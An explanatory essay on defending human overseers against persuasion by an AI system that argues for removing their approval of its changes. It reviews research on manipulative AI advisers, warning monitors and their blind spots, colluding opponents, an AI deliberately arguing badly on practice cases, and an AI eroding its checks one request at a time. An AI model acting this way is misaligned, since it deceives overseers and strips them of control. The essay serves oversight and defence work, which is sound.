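There is little evidence that AI persuades people better by voice than in writing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated the model's persuasion risk as low for voice and marginally medium for text. In spoken conversations the model shifted opinions 65% as much as a human partner did, and a week later the effect had almost disappeared. But OpenAI tested voice on party preferences and text on particular political topics, so the two ratings aren't directly comparable.

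Later experiments show that a speaking AI can persuade people, but not whether the same AI would have been less persuasive in writing. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about feminism. Opinions shifted in favour of feminism even when the researchers gave the AI no side to argue. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that a speaking AI was more persuasive than a control conversation, but only 24 people used the audio version, and they could also read a transcript. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video had only a small advantage over text for political messages.

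Requiring the AI to argue in writing helps overseers, who can stop, reread and look things up, but it is weak protection by itself. The strongest persuasion results so far all come from text, and writing may even help the AI. If AI systems win by supplying more information than a person can, speech would slow them down, since their average reply in the experiments with debaters would take about two minutes to say aloud.

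Banning charm would probably achieve little too. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the most persuasive assistant was a neutral one that did not refer to the user's background, and warmth had no detectable effect on people's decisions. But Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that flattery was the tactic most associated with success in their conversations. That is only a correlation, and an AI may flatter people more once they start to agree. Forbidding flattery would do no harm, but a memo without it could be just as convincing.

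Removing the live conversation seems more useful, since people changed their views much more after talking with a model than after reading a short message from it. The engineers could collect their questions, send them together and share the written reply. They should also keep their first opinions to themselves. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), earlier research found that people follow wrong AI advice less often if they commit to an answer before seeing it. That benefit seemed to disappear when the AI explained why the person's answer was worse than its own.

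### Shorter memos

A length limit targets the AI advantage best supported by evidence. But AI systems held to human length and speed still matched the coached debaters, so even with a tight limit the overseer faces something like an elite human debater. Hackenburg and colleagues also found the limit hard to enforce by instruction. Some models kept writing too much and others too little, so they had to adjust the target every day.

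It would also be better to limit claims than words, because the engineers spend their week checking claims, and *Just the Facts* showed that an AI can cut its word count sharply while keeping most of its claims. If each of the five engineers can spare eight hours and a claim takes an hour to check, they can check 40. They could tell the system to make no more than 40 factual claims, and they could send back any memo that makes more.

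A length limit makes omissions harder to interpret, because it gives the system an innocent reason to leave things out. The engineers could treat a missing error rate for the tenth cluster as a bad sign only because the system could easily have included it. Under a strict limit, the system may have run out of room. It also has a reason to fill the space with its most favourable evidence. The engineers can reduce this problem by listing the figures they want from every cluster and exempting those figures from the limit, so that it applies only to the system's own argument.

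### Waiting before deciding

Researchers have tested making people wait as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a doctor may have to pause and name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and chose a replacement. They had help from a simulated AI that was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for them, decide before seeing them, or ask for them.

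When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people shown its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing design. The first group found the right ingredient 8% of the time and the second group 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. For the whole decision, including the replacement, people followed wrong advice 30% of the time without a forcing design and 26% with one, a difference that could be chance. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that waiting has any special value.

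*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that when people reported high trust in an AI, making them wait 10 seconds between seeing its advice and deciding led them to follow wrong advice less often. A 10-second "AI is thinking" message before the advice, meant to make distrustful people take it more seriously, did not help. There is also some evidence that hurrying people increases their reliance on AI advice. In a pathology task described in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

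Extra time doesn't always help, especially when people feel that a lot depends on the answer. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose a made-up disease in cartoon creatures, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Some had more money to lose and read that the disease was life-threatening. They took longer over each case than the others but followed the AI's wrong advice more often. People who thought for longer were more likely to stick to their own correct answer when the stakes were low, but not when they were high. People chose how long to think, so the cases they spent longer on may have differed in difficulty from the rest. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may defer to the AI partly to share responsibility. An engineer afraid of being blamed for a bad decision could likewise spend the week persuading herself to agree with the system.

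These waits lasted seconds, whereas an overseer could wait for days or weeks. The closest legal equivalent is a cooling-off period. In the European Union, consumers generally have 14 days to cancel a purchase made online or from a doorstep seller. This protects a homeowner who signed because a salesman wouldn't leave. It does much less for one who signed because the salesman falsely told her that her roof was rotten, since the claim will seem just as sound two weeks later unless someone inspects the roof.

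Waiting improves a decision only if false arguments lose more of their force than true ones. Excitement and pressure fade whether or not the argument is right, but a false figure in the memo loses its force only when someone checks it. A week's wait is therefore mostly wasted if nobody opens the logs. The engineers also can't count on forgetting the argument, since more than a third of the persuasive effect in earlier experiments lasted a month.

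They may forget who made the argument, which is more useful to remember. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes the sleeper effect, in which people remember a claim but no longer connect it with their reason for doubting it, so they find it more believable again. Similarly, in *Source memory for advertisements*, people rated product claims as less credible when a label said that they came from an advertisement rather than a trustworthy product tester, but the difference was much smaller by a later test. After a week, an engineer may remember that very few requests were refused but forget that the system chose that statistic. Rereading the memo on the day of the decision, with the author's name and interest at the top, would be an easy precaution.

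### Limiting contact

One forum post proposes much stricter limits for AI systems that are mildly superhuman at persuasion. Only a few specially screened employees would talk to a new system. They would work in pairs, send less than one message every four minutes, and take an hour's break after each hour. A weaker model would rephrase the system's messages, and perhaps also the employees' messages so that the system learned less about them. The system might be allowed to produce only mathematical proofs, code and scientific text. It would keep no memory of the employees, and they would have no power over the company's infrastructure.

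The author makes three assumptions. The first is that neither people nor software can easily detect manipulation, which the author gives only a 45% chance of being true. The second is that persuasion works gradually, so no single sentence can take over a reader's mind. The third is that someone whom the system has persuaded can't persuade a colleague in the same way.

Nobody has tested these measures together, though research on particular measures gives some idea of their strengths and weaknesses. The author suggests training a strong model to steer a weaker one that stands in for the human, but expects the strong model to find odd inputs that work on the weak model but wouldn't work on people.

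The limit on messages looks too generous. Even at one message every four minutes, an employee could exchange up to 15 messages with the system in an hour. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the restricted AI shifted people's views by nearly 10 points in conversations averaging about six turns. An hour's break might help a tired reader, but the system could make a full case before the first break.

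Rephrasing would remove tone, emphasis and perhaps hints aimed at a particular reader. It would be less effective against a system that persuades by giving people many facts, because a good paraphrase keeps the facts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that it can be difficult to write texts that differ only in how persuasive they are. The weaker model may remove too much and drop a qualification that mattered. It may also remove too little, leaving the engineers with the same argument in plainer prose, which they may trust more because they think it has been made safe.

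Restricting what an AI can say can make it much less persuasive. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues had an AI dispute an answer that each person had got right, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI talked 42% of people out of the right answer in a conversation of up to five minutes. When it could only state the wrong answer, without giving reasons, 17% of people adopted it. Such a restriction might suit questions where the AI has an interest in the answer. But the researchers found no sign that these bare answers were more persuasive when they were true, so the restriction may reduce the influence of good advice as well as bad.

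A second reader is useful if the two people judge separately. In the post's version, one member of the pair sees each reply first and decides whether to pass it on. This could stop an obvious attempt at manipulation, though the first reader is not protected. If the two readers discuss the memo before forming their own views, they may just become more confident, as the groups who discussed debates did.

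The most important proposal is to separate the people who read the system's arguments from those who can act on them. The five engineers currently do both, so persuading three of them might be enough to end the approvals. If two engineers read the memo and someone else decided, the system would have to persuade someone who had not read its arguments.

The person deciding still needs information, and whatever the readers pass along may carry the AI's argument with it. The experiments suggest that persuasion depends on information, which is easy to pass on. If it depended on a personal relationship with the AI, it might not spread. An engineer convinced by a dozen facts can repeat all of them to the person deciding. She may even be more persuasive than the memo, because she is a trusted colleague and gains nothing from approval. The readers could pass on only the factual claims and what they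 found when they checked them, without a recommendation. They would then be less likely to become advocates for the AI, though they would still choose what to report.

### Trust built over months

All these rules treat persuasion as something that happens in a particular memo or conversation, which *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues is a mistake. It describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser has been right about many surprising things, including an infrastructure problem that cost $40 million after the politician ignored its warning. The AI then claims that a longtime human adviser is secretly working against the politician. A think-tank report, a remark from the chief of staff and emails from constituents all seem to support the claim, but they all trace back to the AI. The politician never notices an attempt at persuasion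 because the lie looks just like the AI's good advice.

The scenario assumes a hostile AI that is far more capable than people and faces no precautions. But another result from Jones and colleagues suggests that ordinary trust can have a similar effect on a small scale. People first discussed four questions with an AI that was right all four times for some of them and wrong all four times for others. Half the people learned the right answer after each conversation. The AI then disputed their answer to another question, which they had answered correctly and confidently. The table shows how many of those who talked with the AI then gave up their correct answer.

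| The AI's first four answers | People who learned the right answers | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Among people who learned the right answers, the AI was about three times as successful at persuading them if it had a good record. Without that feedback, its record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. The people who gave way to the accurate AI had reason to, because it had already contradicted them twice on questions where they felt sure and had been right both times.

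The participants were psychology students answering puzzles in short chats, and nobody has run the same experiment on engineers over several months. Still, the result suggests a problem for overseers. Checking a system's everyday work protects them from one that is often wrong, but it builds their trust in one that is wrong only about its own supervision. Rules about the memo's length or format don't reduce the trust overseers already have when they start reading it.

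The objection is also economic, because someone who restricts a very useful adviser works more slowly than someone who doesn't, and may fall behind them. People may also resent the restrictions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the designs that most reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. If every request meant a week's wait and a second reader, the engineers would soon look for ways around the rules.

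The best reply is that the company doesn't need these rules for every request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineers take the system's advice 2,000 times a year, and that the full set of limits adds 40 working hours to each decision. Applying the limits every time would take 80,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 full-time employees. Applying them only to the ten decisions that would be hardest to reverse would take 400 hours. A company can spare that much time even if its competitors have no such rules. Dropping human approval belongs among the ten, because it would also remove one of the ways the engineers might discover they had made a mistake.

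This answers the complaint about cost better than the one about trust. The engineers would still come to those ten decisions after months of good advice. The company could give the decisions to people who don't work with the system every day, but those people would know less about the machines. It could also follow a suggestion in the post about powerful misaligned AIs and avoid giving copies of the system a large shared memory. The copies would then find it harder to tell different people the same false story.

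Someone also has to recognise which decisions are hard to reverse. A system could gradually reduce the checks on it by requesting to skip approval for one minor setting this month and another the next, and no single request would look important enough for the full rules. The company could guard against this by tracking the approvals it has dropped since its last full review and applying the rules to them together.

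## Having the argument checked before the overseer decides

Even with a short written memo and a week's wait, the engineers still have to work out for themselves whether the memo is right. They could get help, or split the memo into pieces small enough for somebody to check properly. Either way, the aim is to accept fewer false claims without rejecting many more true ones.

### An adviser that warns the reader

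Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested an AI adviser that monitors a conversation between a person and another AI and privately warns the person. The other AI, called the adversary, argues for a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker of two candidates hired. The target, who makes the decision, is a person or, in simulations, another AI model. The warden, a separate model, reads the whole conversation except the adversary's private reasoning. After each message from the adversary, it either sends nothing or sends the target a note of two or three sentences that rates the risk and suggests one thing to do. It can't block anything, and the target may ignore the notes.

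The researchers told the warden to leave routine requests alone and step in only for clear signs of manipulation, such as false urgency, appeals to guilt, or pressure that grows when the target resists.

In the human study, 120 people each went through four scenarios, two with an adversary and two with an honest AI helper. Some had a warden throughout and others never had one. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. People made the adversary's target decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

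| Scenario | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points |
| File access | The user's whole home directory, for a simple website | 39 points |
| Board pitch | A bold strategy that the data didn't favour | 38 points |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points (could be chance) |

The hiring result is probably the most relevant to the memo, because choosing between two candidates means weighing their merits, much as the memo asks the engineers to weigh hours saved against risks. In the file access scenario, by contrast, the warden could point out that nobody needs a whole home directory to build a website.

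The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI helper was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring scenario, the warden often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. It also warned one investor that an honest broker kept emphasising a particular fund, which was in fact the best one. Some of the caution was harmless, since people who refused an honest request for access to a folder usually offered to send the specific files instead.

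Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose one request in 100 is manipulative and the warden has the same effects as in the study. Per 100 requests, it would prevent about 0.35 manipulated decisions and spoil about 8.5 good ones, or roughly 24 spoiled for each one prevented. That would make the warden a poor choice for everyday requests, but it could be worth using for the few decisions that are very hard to reverse.

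### When the adviser is weaker than the persuader

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in 14 scenarios, with AI models in every role. In one scenario, an AI system confined to a secure environment asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. In another, a lead researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model despite three unresolved problems. Adding a warden cut the adversary's success from 34.7% to 12.3%. It also cut the honest helper's success by 14.8 points, a larger drop than in the human study.

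To vary the warden's ability, the researchers used the strongest model in each of seven families as the adversary and the weakest as the target. The adversary succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no more capable than the target, 12.8% against one of intermediate ability, and 10.8% against one as capable as itself. Most of the protection therefore came from having a warden, whatever its ability.

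This is encouraging for overseers, since noticing pressure may take less skill than applying it well. But the simulated targets followed the warden's warnings much more closely than people did. The researchers also didn't mention a warden in the adversaries' instructions or train the adversaries against one. With such training, an adversary could presumably learn a fixed warden's weaknesses, as other models learned those of fixed AI judges.

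The warden's explanations seem to matter, since in simulations the adversary's success was 23 points lower when the warden explained its concern than when it only announced a risk. Telling the target to be sceptical, with no warden, also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. Wachowiak and colleagues haven't established whether people respond to the content of the advice or are just more careful when a warden is there.

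Two other experiments with human participants support the general idea. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an AI model with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, an interface labelled the model's manipulative tactics and disclosed its aim during the conversation. Those people's beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim than the beliefs of people without the interface. But everyone talked to a manipulative model, so the experiment can't show how much the labels would have damaged trust in an honest one. In earlier interviews, people had mostly ignored a side panel that listed every tactic, because it gave them too much to read.

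In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a presentation with help from an AI system that sometimes steered their choices. Without intervention, people followed the steering 71.7% of the time. Warnings shown while the AI was steering them reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, the figure was 63.0%, which wasn't clearly different from either of the others. Teaching people about manipulative tactics beforehand didn't significantly help.

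In the same experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the warnings didn't significantly change how often people flagged one. The warnings apparently changed what people did without making them better at recognising manipulation. So if an engineer said she didn't feel manipulated, her colleagues would learn very little from it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite research showing that people get used to repeated warnings, and that a monitor's errors can steer people away from accurate information.

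All these advisers check mainly for suspicious tactics, and a memo of 40 true facts, carefully chosen from a thousand, may not use any. A warden that reads only the memo can't detect what the system left out. The lack of a warning could even do harm, because people tend to trust the warden. Participants in the human study rated their trust in their warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average.

### Breaking the argument into pieces

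Tor Økland Barstad suggests a different kind of check in *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, where the AI system would submit its argument as a network of small pieces. Each piece is either an assumption, which a rater accepts or rejects, or a single step of reasoning, for which the rater says only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Raters judge each piece separately, preferably without knowing what the whole argument is about, so that their opinion of the final conclusion can't influence them.

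Barstad proposes that software predict how various people would rate each piece of the argument, so that people needn't rate every piece themselves. A scoring rule would combine the predictions, perhaps giving more weight to people who are hard to fool. The rule could also ban forms of argument that tend to mislead. Barstad intends the proposal for future systems with superhuman abilities, and it depends on software that can predict human judgement accurately.

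One part of the proposal would be useful to the engineers now. Barstad asks how much "wiggle room" a scoring rule leaves, meaning whether an AI system can build high-scoring arguments for both a claim and its opposite. The engineers could have the system write a second network arguing for keeping the approvals. If both networks pass, passing is weak evidence for either conclusion.

If only one network passes, the result is harder to interpret. Barstad's method assumes that the AI tries equally hard every time, but the system may have made less effort on the side it didn't like. A scoring rule can also be wrong even if it never gives high scores to arguments for opposite conclusions, for instance if it gives high scores only to arguments for fewer checks.

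Ought, a research organisation, ran a small experiment on rating arguments piece by piece (Ought, 2020). Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them, some true and some false. They supported each claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that counted against it. Other participants, who hadn't read the review, each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument passed only if all its steps did.

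Across 49 arguments with 207 steps in total, 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones passed under the best settings, a likelihood ratio of about 10. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. Under another reasonable setting, 12 true claims and nine false ones passed, a ratio of about 1.4. The raters disagreed so much about individual steps that the outcome depended heavily on how the researchers combined their answers.

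### How every piece can pass and the whole still mislead

In eight of those nine false acceptances, raters failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The claim sounds well supported because the points offered for it were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread.

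The memo could mislead in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that it contains these five pieces:

1. Engineers refused 12 of the system's requests last year.
2. A later review found that all 12 were harmless.
3. So the refusals prevented no harm.
4. Approvals can prevent harm only when an engineer refuses a request.
5. So the approvals prevented no harm.

The first two pieces are true, and the third and fifth follow from what comes before them. The fourth looks like common sense to a rater who knows nothing about the company. But the system also withdrew 30 requests after engineers asked questions about them, and four of those would have caused outages. None of the pieces mentions the withdrawn requests, so the raters have no reason to think of them.

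Strict rules do help a little here. They force the system to state the fourth piece openly, and an engineer who remembers the withdrawals could then reject it. Arguments from probability are harder to protect, because they can mislead without relying on any false assumption. If a conclusion follows logically from true premises, no further fact can make it false. But a conclusion that is only likely, given some of the evidence, can become very unlikely given the rest. Ought describes false claims $S$ for which a short quotation $q$ is good evidence by itself, while the full text $t$ cancels it:

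$$P(S\mid q)>0.6,\qquad P(S\mid q,t)<0.1.$$

In one case, the quotations included the words "kids" and "brats" for some activists, which made it seem likely that they were in high school. The rest of the review showed that they were adults, one of them a college graduate. A rater who saw only the quotations could reason perfectly and still accept the false claim.

Piecemeal checking therefore needs at least one person who reads everything and looks for what is missing. In Ought's experiment, the experts who chose the opposing quotations had read the full review, but the rules let them reply only with quotations, so they could not point out that the support for the claim about the Chinese ban never mentions what the reviewer was glad about. Ought concluded that the experts should be able to explain their objections in their own words.

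### An opponent for a real decision

The engineers could assign a person or another AI system to argue against the memo. In debate experiments, the researchers give the opponent whatever it needs, but a company would have to provide that itself.

The opponent needs the same facts as the memo's author, so it must be able to search the original logs. A summary written by the system would omit the withdrawn requests too. The opponent also needs enough time to search, and it must be free to point out that something is missing as well as to quote certified excerpts from the logs.

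The opponent needs a reason to find real flaws. The company could pay a human opponent for every flaw that the engineers confirm, and deduct something for each one that turns out to be wrong. Without the deduction, the opponent would earn the most by objecting to everything, as the DeepMind critic came close to doing. An AI opponent's incentives come from the rewards its developer used in training. If that training taught it to be agreeable, instructions to be critical may not change much.

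Finally, the opponent must not share the goals of the memo's author, which rules out a second copy of the system. A manager whose bonus depends on faster releases has a similar conflict of interest. An outside auditor would be a better choice, perhaps with an AI model from another developer to help search the logs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an independent opponent convinces the engineers of a serious flaw in 70 of 100 unsound memos and 10 of 100 sound ones. If it fails to convince them, the likelihood ratio in favour of the memo being sound is 0.9/0.3, or 3, which raises an engineer's probability that the memo is sound from 30% to 56%.

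Suppose the opponent is just as honest but shares the blind spots behind half of the unsound memos, so it exposes only 35 unsound memos. If it finds nothing, the ratio is about 1.4, and the engineer should raise the estimated probability that the memo is sound only to 37%. An opponent that is secretly cooperating with the author might raise a few minor objections whatever the memo contained. Its failure to find a serious flaw would have a ratio of 1, though the engineers might mistake its objections for a thorough review.

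The company could estimate these rates by removing important facts from old memos and counting how many of the omissions the opponent finds. This would expose an opponent that is incompetent or shares the author's blind spots. It would be less reliable at detecting collusion, because an opponent that recognised the test could report every planted omission and still not report the real ones.

### Criteria and defaults set in advance

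An opponent's objections may leave the engineers with a long dispute they can't settle. They should therefore agree beforehand, ideally before anyone opens the memo, on what evidence would be enough and what they'll do if they don't get it. A persuasive memo can change what a reader thinks is important as well as what she thinks is true. If ten pages of it are about wasted hours, she may start to think the decision is mainly about hours.

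For example, the engineers might require three months in which they go on approving every change but record separately which ones they would have stopped. They might also require error rates from all ten clusters and a way to restore the approvals within an hour. If any of these is missing when they decide, the approvals stay. The system then can't get the approvals removed by confusing the engineers with an obfuscated argument, because the approvals stay unless every requirement is met.

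The engineers can work out how sure they need to be from the costs of each mistake. Let $k$ be how many times worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal, and $p$ the probability that dropping the approvals is safe. Saying yes has the lower expected cost only if $(1-p)k<p$, which means

$$p>\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

If a wrong approval is nine times worse than a wrong rejection, an overseer needs to be 90% sure before approving. An engineer who starts out 30% sure needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 21 to reach 90%. If she works out that number before reading the argument, she will find it harder to persuade herself afterwards that a good impression is enough.

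The memo may raise a good point that the criteria don't cover. The engineers could then revise the criteria for the next decision, but not for this one, if someone who hasn't read the memo agrees to the change. This would delay some good ideas by a few months.

Keeping things as they are also isn't always the cautious option. Suppose the engineers want to add a new check and the system argues against it. If an unresolved argument always left the current limits in place, the system could block the check just by making the question confusing. A better default would be to add the check for a trial period. In both cases, whoever wants the system to have less supervision should have to justify it.

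### Testing the overseers on known cases

All these measures depend on how well particular people use them, and the company can test that. It could have the system write memos for 20 claims that are true and 20 that are false, where somebody already knows the answers but the engineers don't. It could then repeat the test with an adviser, using 40 new memos of similar difficulty because the engineers would remember the old ones. Suppose the results are as follows:

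| | True memos accepted | False memos accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Belief after acceptance, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adviser | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1.5 | 39% |
| With an adviser | 17 of 20 (85%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2.8 | 55% |

With the adviser's help, the engineers accept one fewer true memo and six fewer false ones, so their acceptance is better evidence that a memo is right. But 55% is still far below the 90% they need, so they shouldn't drop the approvals just because the memo has convinced them. They would also need evidence from outside the memo, such as the three months of records.

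Forty memos are too few for a precise answer. If the adviser made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 12 and 6 would turn up about one time in nine. The actual rate of false acceptances with the adviser could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. If the 85% is about right, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.9. The company could narrow this range by testing more memos, though each one takes up the engineers' time. The same test could show whether a panel's vote is better than its members' individual verdicts.

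A more serious problem is that practice cases may not resemble the real one. Like the questions in experiments, they need known answers, so they will probably be easier. People who know that half the memos are false will read them more suspiciously than a real memo that comes after months of good advice. They also know that nothing will go wrong if they make a mistake.

The system may also behave differently when a memo is for practice. If it can tell, it could deliberately argue badly for the false claims, which would make the engineers look harder to fool than they are. Even without such a plan, it might put less effort into a case it was assigned than into one that benefits it.

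The company can reduce some of these differences by using past proposals whose results are known, with the dates and names removed. It could also mix practice memos into ordinary work unannounced, much as airports test their screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The engineers would then have to treat every memo as possibly false, which is useful in itself. But the company can't know the right answer to a practice memo about the system's own supervision unless it has already dropped some approvals and seen what happened. Test results are therefore safer to use as a reason for distrust than for trust. Engineers who accept 60% of false practice memos are unlikely to do better on the real one, while those who accept few may have had easier cases.

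| Measure | Burden it removes from the overseer | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser that gives warnings | Noticing pressure and manipulation alone | In a study of 120 people, a manipulative AI's success fell from 65% to 30%; two other experiments also found benefits | False alarms, and little help against true but selective facts |
| Network of small pieces | Following the whole argument at once | A test on 49 short arguments gave good results under some settings and poor ones under others | Many raters, and omissions that no single rater can see |
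| Assigned opponent | Finding the flaws and missing facts | Indirect, from debate experiments | A second expert or system with full access, and false reassurance if it shares the author's errors or interests |
| Criteria and defaults set in advance | Deciding what counts as enough while under the memo's influence | Reasoning about the costs of each mistake, not experiments | Some good requests refused or delayed |
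| Practice cases with known answers | Guessing how easily the system can fool them | The method is standard in experiments, but its results may not carry over to real decisions | Dozens of memos to prepare and read |
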